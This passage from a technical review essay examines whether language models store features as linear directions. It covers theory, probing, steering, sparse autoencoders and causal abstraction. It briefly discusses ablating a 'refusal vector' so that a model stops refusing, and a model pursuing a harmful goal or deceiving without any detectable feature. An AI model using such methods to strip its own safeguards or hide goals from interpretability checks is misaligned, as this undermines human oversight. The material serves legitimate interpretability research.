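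Even where the argument works, it supports linear accessibility rather than linear representation. In the network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, the next layer could read "red" in one step, although red does not add the same vector to the activations for every shape.

Additive storage has a different source, the network's architecture. The last step of a feedforward layer multiplies the neurons' values by a matrix, so its output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, weighted by those values. If a neuron computes a feature, the layer automatically writes that feature along a direction. But most neurons don't seem to match single features, so this doesn't explain why sentiment, for example, would have a direction.

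### What the training objective rewards

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from next-token prediction instead. In its simplified model of language, a set of yes-or-no concepts underlies the text, and each token has a unique combination of values for these concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word refers to someone royal, but not whether that person is male or female. The settled concepts determine the probabilities of the open ones.

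The language model in this theory has no layers. It learns one vector *h* for each context and one vector γ(*y*) for each token, and applies the softmax to their dot products.

Suppose first that the odds of female to male are the same in every context that leaves gender open, regardless of other concepts such as profession. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are *h* · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), so γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(actress) − γ(actor) must have the same dot product with every such *h*. The two differences are therefore identical within the space that these context vectors span. The condition holds if all concepts are independent, but it is too strict for real text, where the odds of female to male depend on the profession.

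The second argument, which is the main contribution, uses contexts that settle gender. Let $h_F$ be the vector for a female context, $h_M$ the vector for a male one, and *v* = γ(queen) − γ(king). "King" should have almost no probability in the female context, and "queen" almost none in the male one. Training therefore tries to make both of these ratios small:

$$\frac{P(\text{king})}{P(\text{queen})} = e^{-h_F \cdot v}, \qquad \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = e^{h_M \cdot v}.$$

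Their sum is the loss of a classifier that separates the two contexts. This loss never reaches zero but keeps falling as *v* gets longer. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent on such a loss turns *v* towards the direction that separates the contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts, not the word pair, so every pair that differs only in gender ends up with the same direction.

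For example, let $h_F$ be (1, 1) and $h_M$ be (−1, 1). The loss is then

$$e^{-v_1 - v_2} + e^{-v_1 + v_2} = e^{-v_1}\,(e^{v_2} + e^{-v_2}).$$

The part in brackets is smallest when $v_2$ is 0, and the factor in front keeps shrinking as $v_1$ grows. The difference for "king" and "queen" might start at (0, 1) and the one for "actor" and "actress" at (0, −2), but both turn towards (1, 0).

If training also adjusts the context vectors, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other with equal lengths, $h_F - h_M$ turns towards the same direction, so the vector added to change gender would match the one used to measure it.

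These theorems cover only one concept and a simplified part of the loss. They also assume that one of the words has zero probability in a given context. If "king" has a small probability in female contexts, *v* stops growing at a finite length, and its final direction can depend on the odds for that word pair.

In simulations, Jiang and colleagues trained their model on random sets of three to seven concepts, with as many dimensions as concepts. Difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2 7B, they compared the activations of translated sentences with the unembedding vectors of translated words. Matching language pairs were aligned more closely than unrelated concepts, but less closely than in the simulations.

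Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure doesn't depend on the choice of architecture. Their simulations support this, since the simulated model has no layers and therefore no next layer that could favor linear structure. But the softmax is still computed from dot products with the activations, so the result may be a special case of the argument from architecture.

### Must equivalent models share the same structure?

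The training objective depends only on a model's predictions. If two models could make identical predictions and only one had linear features, the objective alone could not explain those features. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) examines when two such models can exist.

The simplest case, which earlier researchers had proved, takes only a few steps. Suppose two models with *d* dimensions give the same next-token probabilities for every text. Subtract the vector of one reference token from all the unembedding vectors, and call the results $\gamma_0(y)$ in the first model and $\tilde\gamma_0(y)$ in the second. The log-odds are equal, so

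$$h(x) \cdot \gamma_0(y) = \tilde h(x) \cdot \tilde\gamma_0(y)$$

for every text *x* and token *y*. Now choose *d* tokens whose vectors are linearly independent in the first model, and make these vectors the rows of a matrix *G*. Let $\tilde G$ be the matrix for the same tokens in the second model. Then $G\,h(x) = \tilde G\,\tilde h(x)$, and therefore

$$h(x) = G^{-1}\tilde G\,\tilde h(x).$$

One model's activations are a fixed matrix times the other's. If the activations also span the whole space, this matrix is invertible. Parallel differences then stay parallel, so either both models have them or neither does, though angles and lengths can still differ between the models.

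Marconato and colleagues extend this to models of different sizes and to vectors that don't fill the space. In that case, the models share only the parts of their vectors that affect the dot products. For example, if every $\gamma_0(y)$ has a zero in its third coordinate, the third coordinate of *h* could be any function of the text, even a nonlinear one, without changing the predictions.

Their main theorem concerns *relational linearity*. A model has this property for a question such as "Is the text written in English?" if adding the question changes the relevant part of the activations by a fixed matrix and a fixed vector:

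$$h(\text{text} + \text{question}) = A\,h(\text{text}) + c.$$

A linear probe can then predict the model's answer from its activations before the question appears. If the subspaces involved meet certain conditions, either all models that make the same predictions have this property or none do.

The result could explain why linear properties are so widespread, but not why they arise. It applies only to models that make identical predictions, which separately trained models never quite do. Published plots also show more parallelism than the theorem guarantees, since they include parts of the vectors that don't affect predictions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the choice of dimension, the training algorithm or the architecture may rule out the more distorted models.

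They also prove that, within the part that affects predictions, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds for one pair are the same constant multiple of the log-odds for the other in every context. At the last layer, this kind of linearity is therefore a pattern in the model's predictions. Since a well-trained model's predictions follow its data, the data should affect which relations become linear.

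### How often facts appear together

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, whose training data are public.

For a sentence such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", they took the activation vector *s* at the musician's name in a middle layer and the vector *o* that predicts the instrument at the last layer. They then approximated everything the network does in between with one matrix and one constant vector for the whole relation:

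$$o \approx W s + c.$$

They estimated *W* and *c* from eight examples by averaging how the network's output responds to small changes in *s*, then rescaled *W*. This sense of "linear" is broader than a single direction, because *W* can map each subject to a different object.

To test the approximation, they used it to edit the name's activations so that the model would predict another musician's instrument. The share of successful edits, which they call *causality*, correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. The correlation was only 0.66 with subject frequency alone and 0.59 with object frequency alone.

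Relations reached an average causality above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues also tested OLMo checkpoints from different stages of training, and the stage made little difference once a relation had passed the threshold.

The model sometimes knew relations that were rare in its training data. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The edits worked only 44% of the time, so the model must retrieve many of these facts in a way that one matrix doesn't capture, perhaps by storing them individually.

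Merullo and colleagues also fitted a regression on OLMo-7B that used these measurements to predict how often the objects appeared in the training data. When they applied it to GPT-J, 65% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual frequency, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's accuracy and output probabilities. But the measurements helped little in predicting how often subject and object appeared *together*, which is the quantity in the thresholds.

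All of this evidence is correlational, and Lee and colleagues list causation as an open question. Common relations such as capitals may also be more regular than rare ones. Researchers could separate the effects of frequency and regularity by training models on the same facts at different frequencies.

### How truth could become a direction

Truth probes work across many subjects, which is harder to explain by the frequency of any one relation. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear with other true statements in natural text, and false statements with other false ones, as in the data for their one-layer transformer.

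Each four-token sequence in the toy data contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Knowing which case applies makes the last token easier to predict, by one bit when the two cases are equally common and there are very many attributes.

A one-layer transformer can detect the difference by cancellation. In the solution they analyse, "France" adds the vector for "Paris" and subtracts the one for "France", while "Paris" adds "France" and subtracts "Paris". A true pair therefore cancels out. "France, Rome" leaves

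*Paris* − *France* + *Italy* − *Rome*.

Every false pair leaves a different remainder, so no single direction represents truth at this stage. The rescaling step, which earlier formulas left out, creates one. In a simplified example, suppose every activation vector also contains a constant part of length 1, at right angles to the rest, and the four leftover vectors are orthogonal with length 1. The total length is then 1 after a true pair and √5 after a false one. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 leaves the constant part at 1 after a true pair but shrinks it to 0.45 after a false one, so a dot product with the constant part can separate the two cases. The same step makes the model more confident in its memorised answer after a true statement.

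One version of the model learned all its weights from data in which 99% of sequences were true. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and the linear truth signal emerged abruptly after about 7,500. The signal didn't emerge when every sequence was true. Small transformers trained on sentences about real facts went through the same two phases.

The evidence that natural text has this pattern is weaker. In a set of news articles, 2.1% of the events were labelled as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance predicts. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so the arrest in "police did not arrest anyone" counts as false even though the sentence may be true.

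Llama 3 8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. The right answer to a question was 4.55 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones, and adding a truth vector at layer 11 tended to raise its probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible explanation and don't expect large models to use exactly the same one.

### How directions align during training

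The theorems of Jiang and colleagues predict perfect alignment if training on their simplified problem continues forever. Real networks usually don't reach perfect alignment, and alignment can rise and then fall. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives how alignment changes throughout training in a simple network.

Suppose the inputs are squares and circles, each either red or blue. Among red shapes, the difference between the average activations for squares and circles gives one "shape" vector, and blue shapes give another. Yang and colleagues study the cosine similarity α of these two vectors. The higher α is, the better a shape probe trained on red shapes works on blue ones.

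Let *s* be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let *c* be 1 for red and −1 for blue. We can write the average activations for each combination as

$$m + sS + cC + sc\,X,$$

where *X* is a component for the exclusive-or of shape and colour. The shape vector is then 2(*S* + *X*) for red and 2(*S* − *X*) for blue. If *S* and *X* are at right angles,

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\|X\|^2}{\|S\|^2}.$$

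Only the exclusive-or component can spoil the alignment.

To get exact solutions, Yang and colleagues assume a network without nonlinear functions, trained on squared error, whose output weights are always at their best values. They also assume that the components are orthogonal in the inputs, the targets and the starting activations. For a network with *L* hidden layers that learn at matching rates, the last hidden layer ends up with

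$$\nu = \nu_{\text{in}}^{1/(L+1)}\;\nu_{\text{out}}^{L/(L+1)},$$

where $\nu_{\text{in}}$ and $\nu_{\text{out}}$ are the same ratio for the inputs and the targets. If these are 0.25 and 0.04, one hidden layer gives α = 0.82 and nine give 0.91. If the targets have no exclusive-or component, as with separate labels for shape and colour, alignment is perfect. Next-token prediction may not meet that condition, because its targets are samples from many possible words.

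The starting weights affect the path to this endpoint but not the endpoint itself. In a network with one hidden layer whose data favour alignment, α rises above its final value and then falls back. The smaller the starting weights, the closer α gets to 1 and the longer it stays there. A network could therefore look perfectly linear when training stops, even though more training would reduce the alignment.

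Several of these predictions held in small image networks (ResNets) trained on coloured shapes. Smaller starting weights gave a higher peak, and deeper networks ended with better alignment.

For very wide layers, Yang and colleagues prove that two nonlinear functions, ReLU and the smoother erf, never strengthen the alignment and generally weaken it. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B by removing the nonlinear function from the feedforward part just before the activations they measured. Alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they tried, such as English to Spanish. Probes transferred at least as well for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

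### Why the middle layers?

Like Park et al.'s theorems, the results of Jiang et al. and Marconato et al. apply only to the last layer. Yet probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, and Lee et al. point out that researchers have found nonlinear representations most often in the last layer.

Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Skean and colleagues that uses information theory, geometry and stability to explain why middle layers often provide better representations. That work doesn't explain why the representations should be more *linear* there, and Lee and colleagues consider the question open. The exact solutions of Yang and colleagues don't explain this either, because alignment in their linear network changes steadily from the inputs to the last hidden layer and so can't peak in the middle.

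Some of the mismatch may come from comparing different features. The theorems describe properties of the next word, such as whether it is "king" or "queen", while most of the experiments test properties of the text so far, such as its sentiment or truth. A model needs several layers to compute the sentiment of a review, and the last layer has to keep only what affects the next token, so we would expect sentiment to be easiest to read somewhere between the early layers and the last.

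Steering has another advantage in the middle layers because later layers can respond to the added vector, whereas a vector added after the last layer can only shift the logits by fixed amounts. A larger steering effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the representation is more linear. Following one feature, such as the gender of the next word, through every layer with both probes and steering would show how much of the mismatch remains.

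## Forms of the hypothesis and what interpretability methods need

Circular features, onion representations and facts that one matrix can't retrieve all show that networks don't store everything along directions. Whether this makes the linear representation hypothesis false depends on how we state it.

### Some features or all of them

Lee and colleagues take two versions of the hypothesis from a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. In the *strong* form, all the features a network uses are linear directions, while the *weak* form requires only that at least some of them are.

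One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form. The small recurrent networks that store position by magnitude are one, and the circles that represent weekdays are another if a direction has to be one-dimensional. Someone could still defend the strong form by loosening the definition of "feature", which Smith describes as a common move.

The weak form has the opposite problem, because one good example makes it true and no later evidence can refute it. If a model stores weekdays on a circle, a defender can reply that the weak form covers only some features and that weekdays were never among them. Lee and colleagues think that most papers on the hypothesis rely on this form, and they question whether it should be called a hypothesis.

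The weak form also gives no reason to expect that the next feature studied will be linear. Even features with the same name can differ. Park, Choe and Veitch studied gender through word pairs such as "king" and "queen", whereas Templeton and colleagues studied gender bias in whole sentences, such as one about asking a nurse a question. Similarly, a result about one model's activations may not hold for its successor.

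### Directions that nobody can interpret

Neither form implies that humans can understand the features. Smith treats this as a separate assumption. A network could compute entirely with linear features that mean nothing to us, or it could store familiar concepts nonlinearly.

Smith gives the example of a loop counter. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to track how many repetitions it has completed. If a model had a direction for such a counter, the direction might not correspond to anything in the text. We would then learn little from the texts that activate it most, and would have to understand the procedure before we could interpret the direction.

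A feature with an obvious label can mislead us too. Smith used SAEs to study how small Pythia models handle relative clauses and found several features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But judging by the texts that most strongly activated them, many of these features seemed to represent something more specific. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which can vary between contexts.

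These distinctions matter for *enumerative safety*, the proposal to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. The proposal would work only if the strong form is true, the list is complete, and we can interpret the features. The weak form is enough for finding some dangerous features, provided that some of them happen to be represented linearly.

### Knowledge without a variable

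Smith also argues that a model may represent something *tacitly*, without having any variable for it, an idea that comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose the chess program AlphaZero chooses move A over move B because it searched many continuations and A led to better positions on average. The program has to store its choice, but it may not store the reason anywhere, since the reason is the outcome of the whole search. Similarly, a bacterium behaves in ways that tend to increase its number of descendants, although no part of it represents that goal. If a language model pursued a harmful goal in this way, searching its activations would not reveal a vector for the goal.

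Smith uses chess only to show that tacit representation is possible, and doesn't expect to find a literal tree search inside a language model. The objection also matters less if we are looking for examples rather than guarantees. A feature for deception would be worth finding even if the model could also deceive without it, but failing to find one wouldn't show that the model is honest.

Smith also objects that citing a feature mostly postpones the explanation. If we say that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we still don't know how the model computes that feature. Similarly, saying that a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it raises the question of how the feature understands the concept. A chess player who consults a mental picture of the board likewise still has to choose a move from the picture.

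This regress ends if we can explain the feature through steps that require no understanding, such as dot products and ReLUs. Such an explanation is short for a feature that just detects Arabic letters, but much longer for one that responds to Arabic grammar. So the regress is a good argument against treating a list of labelled features as an explanation of a model, but it doesn't show that models lack linear features.

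In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have expressed more confidence that the strong view was wrong. Smith now thought the regress had probably always ruled out versions that require each feature to have a single human meaning. It seemed more defensible to Smith that directions are the model's main internal format, whatever they mean, but Smith remained sceptical of that too.

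Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory of atomic features is close to this more defensible version, because its theorems don't require anyone to understand the features. It also bears on a complaint Smith made in 2024. Smith argued that SAEs should converge on a true set of features if one exists, but that nobody had found evidence of this even in toy models. There is now some evidence of partial convergence, mainly from embedding models.

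### A claim specific enough to test

Lee and colleagues make the hypothesis testable by stating it for one feature at a time instead of for "some features". Each claim must be about a specific model, location in the model, feature and distribution *D* of inputs. Specifying the feature means giving its correct value *y*(*x*) for each input, a loss ℓ that measures errors, and a tolerance ε.

The claim also has to say whether it concerns *formation* or *use*. Formation means that a linear probe can recover the feature. If *h*(*x*) is the activation vector at the chosen location, there must be a matrix *W* and a constant vector *c* such that

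$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell\big(W h(x) + c,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The probe's average error is within the tolerance. The model uses the feature if a specified intervention on the representation changes the output as a change in the feature should.

We can apply the formation claim to Othello-GPT, with a tolerance of 5% errors:

| Labels for each square | Moves in the dataset | Best linear probe | Within tolerance? |
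|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, yours, empty | All | 99.6% accurate | Yes |
| Black, white, empty | All | 75.0% accurate | No |
| Black, white, empty | Only odd or only even | Almost perfect | Yes |

The claim also depends on the layer. It fails at the worst layer, where the probe for "mine" and "yours" was 90.9% accurate. As evidence that the model uses this information, we can cite the experiments in which adding a vector changed the represented owner of a disc and the model's predictions changed accordingly.

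The definition requires only that *some* linear probe work, so one probe's failure doesn't show that the definition is unmet. For example, the factuality probe for Gemma 3 gave reversed answers about chakras after a long conversation about them. A probe trained on such conversations might still have worked, in which case the formation claim would be true for those conversations.

Formation is also a weaker claim than its name suggests, because it covers only how a feature is read. In the network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, it would hold for "red", although adding the same fixed vector cannot write "red" for both shapes. Testing a claim about use would reveal this problem if the intervention were to add a fixed vector.

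Few papers are this explicit. Lee and colleagues list more than 35 papers that invoke the hypothesis to justify a linear method, and they list only one, by Merullo and colleagues, as an empirical analysis of when it holds. The other papers' findings still stand as observations, but if the researchers never tried a nonlinear alternative, we can't tell whether it would have worked better.

### Which changes of coordinates leave a claim true

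Yao and colleagues would add one more item to the specification. Some changes to a model's activations are only changes in how we write them down, and a claim should say which changes those are. The more changes a claim survives, the stronger it is:

| Change of coordinates | Example of a claim that survives it |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Two word pairs differ by the same vector |
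| Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and a shift | Two feature vectors are at right angles |
| Rotation, reflection and a shift | A steering vector has length 5 |

Yao and colleagues' main example is the refusal vector of Arditi and colleagues, who used it in two ways. When they added it to the activations, they kept its original length, which affects the result. When they ablated it, they first scaled it to length 1, so only its direction mattered. Both experiments worked, and Arditi and colleagues took them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues consider both operations legitimate but argue that the conclusion drawn from combining them is stronger than either experiment supports.

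The example with cats and happiness shows that a vector can work for one use and fail for the other. The activation vector was (5, 3), with a cat strength of 2, and $a_{\text{cat}}$ was (1, 0). Adding $a_{\text{cat}}$ raises the cat strength by exactly 1. Ablating it leaves (0, 3), and the correct probe vector, (1, −1), then gives a cat strength of −3 instead of 0. Ablation removes too much because it uses $a_{\text{cat}}$ to measure how much to remove, and that measurement includes happiness. If the same thing happened with refusal, the model would still stop refusing, so the success of ablation doesn't show that the vector measures refusal correctly.

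Vector lengths also cause practical confusion. Yao and colleagues compare two popular steering methods. Contrastive Activation Addition adjusts its vectors to a common length across behaviours, while Activation Addition does not, so a steering strength of 2 means different things in the two methods.

Yao and colleagues argue that stating the assumptions researchers already make does more than relabel them, because it makes disagreements more precise. For example, the dispute over right angles between concepts becomes a question about which inner product to use and why.

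### What each method needs

The main interpretability methods depend on different parts of the hypothesis:

| Method | What it needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Linear accessibility | It misses the feature or detects a correlated one |
| Steering | A vector that writes the feature in every context | It works on some inputs and fails or backfires on others |
| Sparse autoencoder | Linear representation, linear accessibility and sparsity | It breaks up, merges or misses features |
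| Circuit tracing | Features that add and keep their meaning | Contributions don't add up, or their labels are wrong |

A feature can be readable by a probe without having a fixed vector that writes it, and the reverse is also possible, so success with either probing or steering is weak evidence that the other will work.

An SAE needs linear representation because its decoder adds up fixed vectors, and linear accessibility because its encoder reads each feature with one dot product. It needs sparsity because many sets of vectors can rebuild the same activations. In a layer with *d* dimensions, any *d* linearly independent vectors can rebuild them exactly if the feature strengths can take any value. Without sparsity, the training loss would not favour separate features for "cat" and "car" over mixtures of the two.

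*Circuit tracing* tries to explain an output by working out how features in one layer affect features in later ones. A later feature reads the activations with some vector *w*, as a probe does, so its reading is a sum with one term, $z_j\,(w \cdot a_j)$, for each earlier feature. Researchers can draw each term as an arrow in a diagram. With *w* = (1, 1), the reading of (5, 3) is 8, of which 2 × 1 = 2 comes from cats and 3 × 2 = 6 from happiness. (To trace effects through attention in this way, researchers hold fixed how much each position takes from the others.)

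Features must also keep the same meaning across contexts. If the first feature meant "cat" in stories and something else in computer code, the arithmetic would still be right, but the diagram would be misleading for code.

These separate terms help to explain why Chris Olah, in the July 2024 note published by Anthropic, was more worried about losing additivity than one-dimensionality. If a feature needs several dimensions, its contribution becomes $w \cdot (V_j z_j)$, where $V_j$ is a matrix and $z_j$ a list of numbers. This is still a separate term, so researchers can draw much the same diagram. Without additivity, there may be no separate terms. Suppose a layer stored cats and happiness together as $z_{\text{cat}}\, z_{\text{happy}}\, a$. With strengths of 2 and 3, the product is 6*a*. Removing either feature removes all 6*a*, so if we measured contributions this way, they would add up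 to 12*a*. We could call the product a new feature, "happy cat text", but then we might need a separate feature for every combination.

### Why some restriction is necessary

Even if some features are nonlinear, dropping the restriction to linear methods altogether causes problems, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The paper studies *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then replace the part of the activations that stands for one variable with its value from another input, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of outputs that match the prediction is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

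Researchers usually allow only linear maps, as in distributed alignment search. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, as long as a few conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
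- The network's layers can follow the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the activations contain enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do and pick activations that lead to that output. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to find in the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences in which two people, Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. They tried to align the algorithm with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, using either linear maps or invertible neural networks.

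With nonlinear maps, accuracy was perfect even for models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn it into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. And a method that assumes features are linear can't be used to prove that they are. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the feature is linear. Otherwise, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has found a principled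 way to do this.

Testing on new kinds of input may be a more useful restriction. When the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences, the nonlinear map had low accuracy, which suggests that it had memorised the names. Other maps may be too hard to learn. In a task about comparing vectors, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy even with nonlinear maps, although the theorem concerns whether a map exists, not whether training finds it.

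### Methods that rely less on fixed directions

Some methods from 2026 replace directions with text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one that uses two language models. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second turns the description back into a vector. Reinforcement learning trains both models together to make the reconstructed vector match the original. The design resembles an SAE with text in place of the list of feature strengths. It needs no fixed vector for each concept, and a sentence can express relations such as who is chasing whom.

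The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions nevertheless read as plausible and become more informative during training. The two models could in principle use a phrase as a code for something other than its ordinary meaning.

*Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Developers usually start from a copy of the model they want to study, which tends to work better than starting from a different one. Barez and colleagues report that, in one study, AI agents given activation oracles and similar tools predicted a model's behavior in altered situations no better than agents that saw only the transcript. Another study found that standard tests of such methods can be solved without access to the model's activations.

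The non-linear dilemma suggests why this is hard. An oracle is itself a language model, which is an extremely flexible map, so it could recover the text from the activations and work out a reasonable answer by itself. That answer might be correct even if the model under study had never computed it. It is therefore essential to compare the oracle with a control system that sees only the text.

Anthropic took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Mackey and colleagues also used, still depends on fixed directions, but it derives them from the model's own computation. For each layer *l*, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final activations at the same position and later ones. They averaged the result over positions and a thousand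 prompts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation vector by $J_l$ and then by the unembedding matrix, with the usual rescaling in between, gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Across successive layers, the top tokens went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven".

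The researchers also split vectors for various concepts into a part built from up to 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically contained only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to change its answer by swapping in one part or the other of another item's vector. Swapping the J-lens part put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength. This is good evidence that fixed directions matter for what a model can report, but it leaves open whether the rest of the activations is linear.

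The J-lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers.

Averaging can also hide effects that depend on context. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the J-lens will miss it. The "yes" vector in Gemma 3 is a partial example, since its effect reversed after the chakras conversation.
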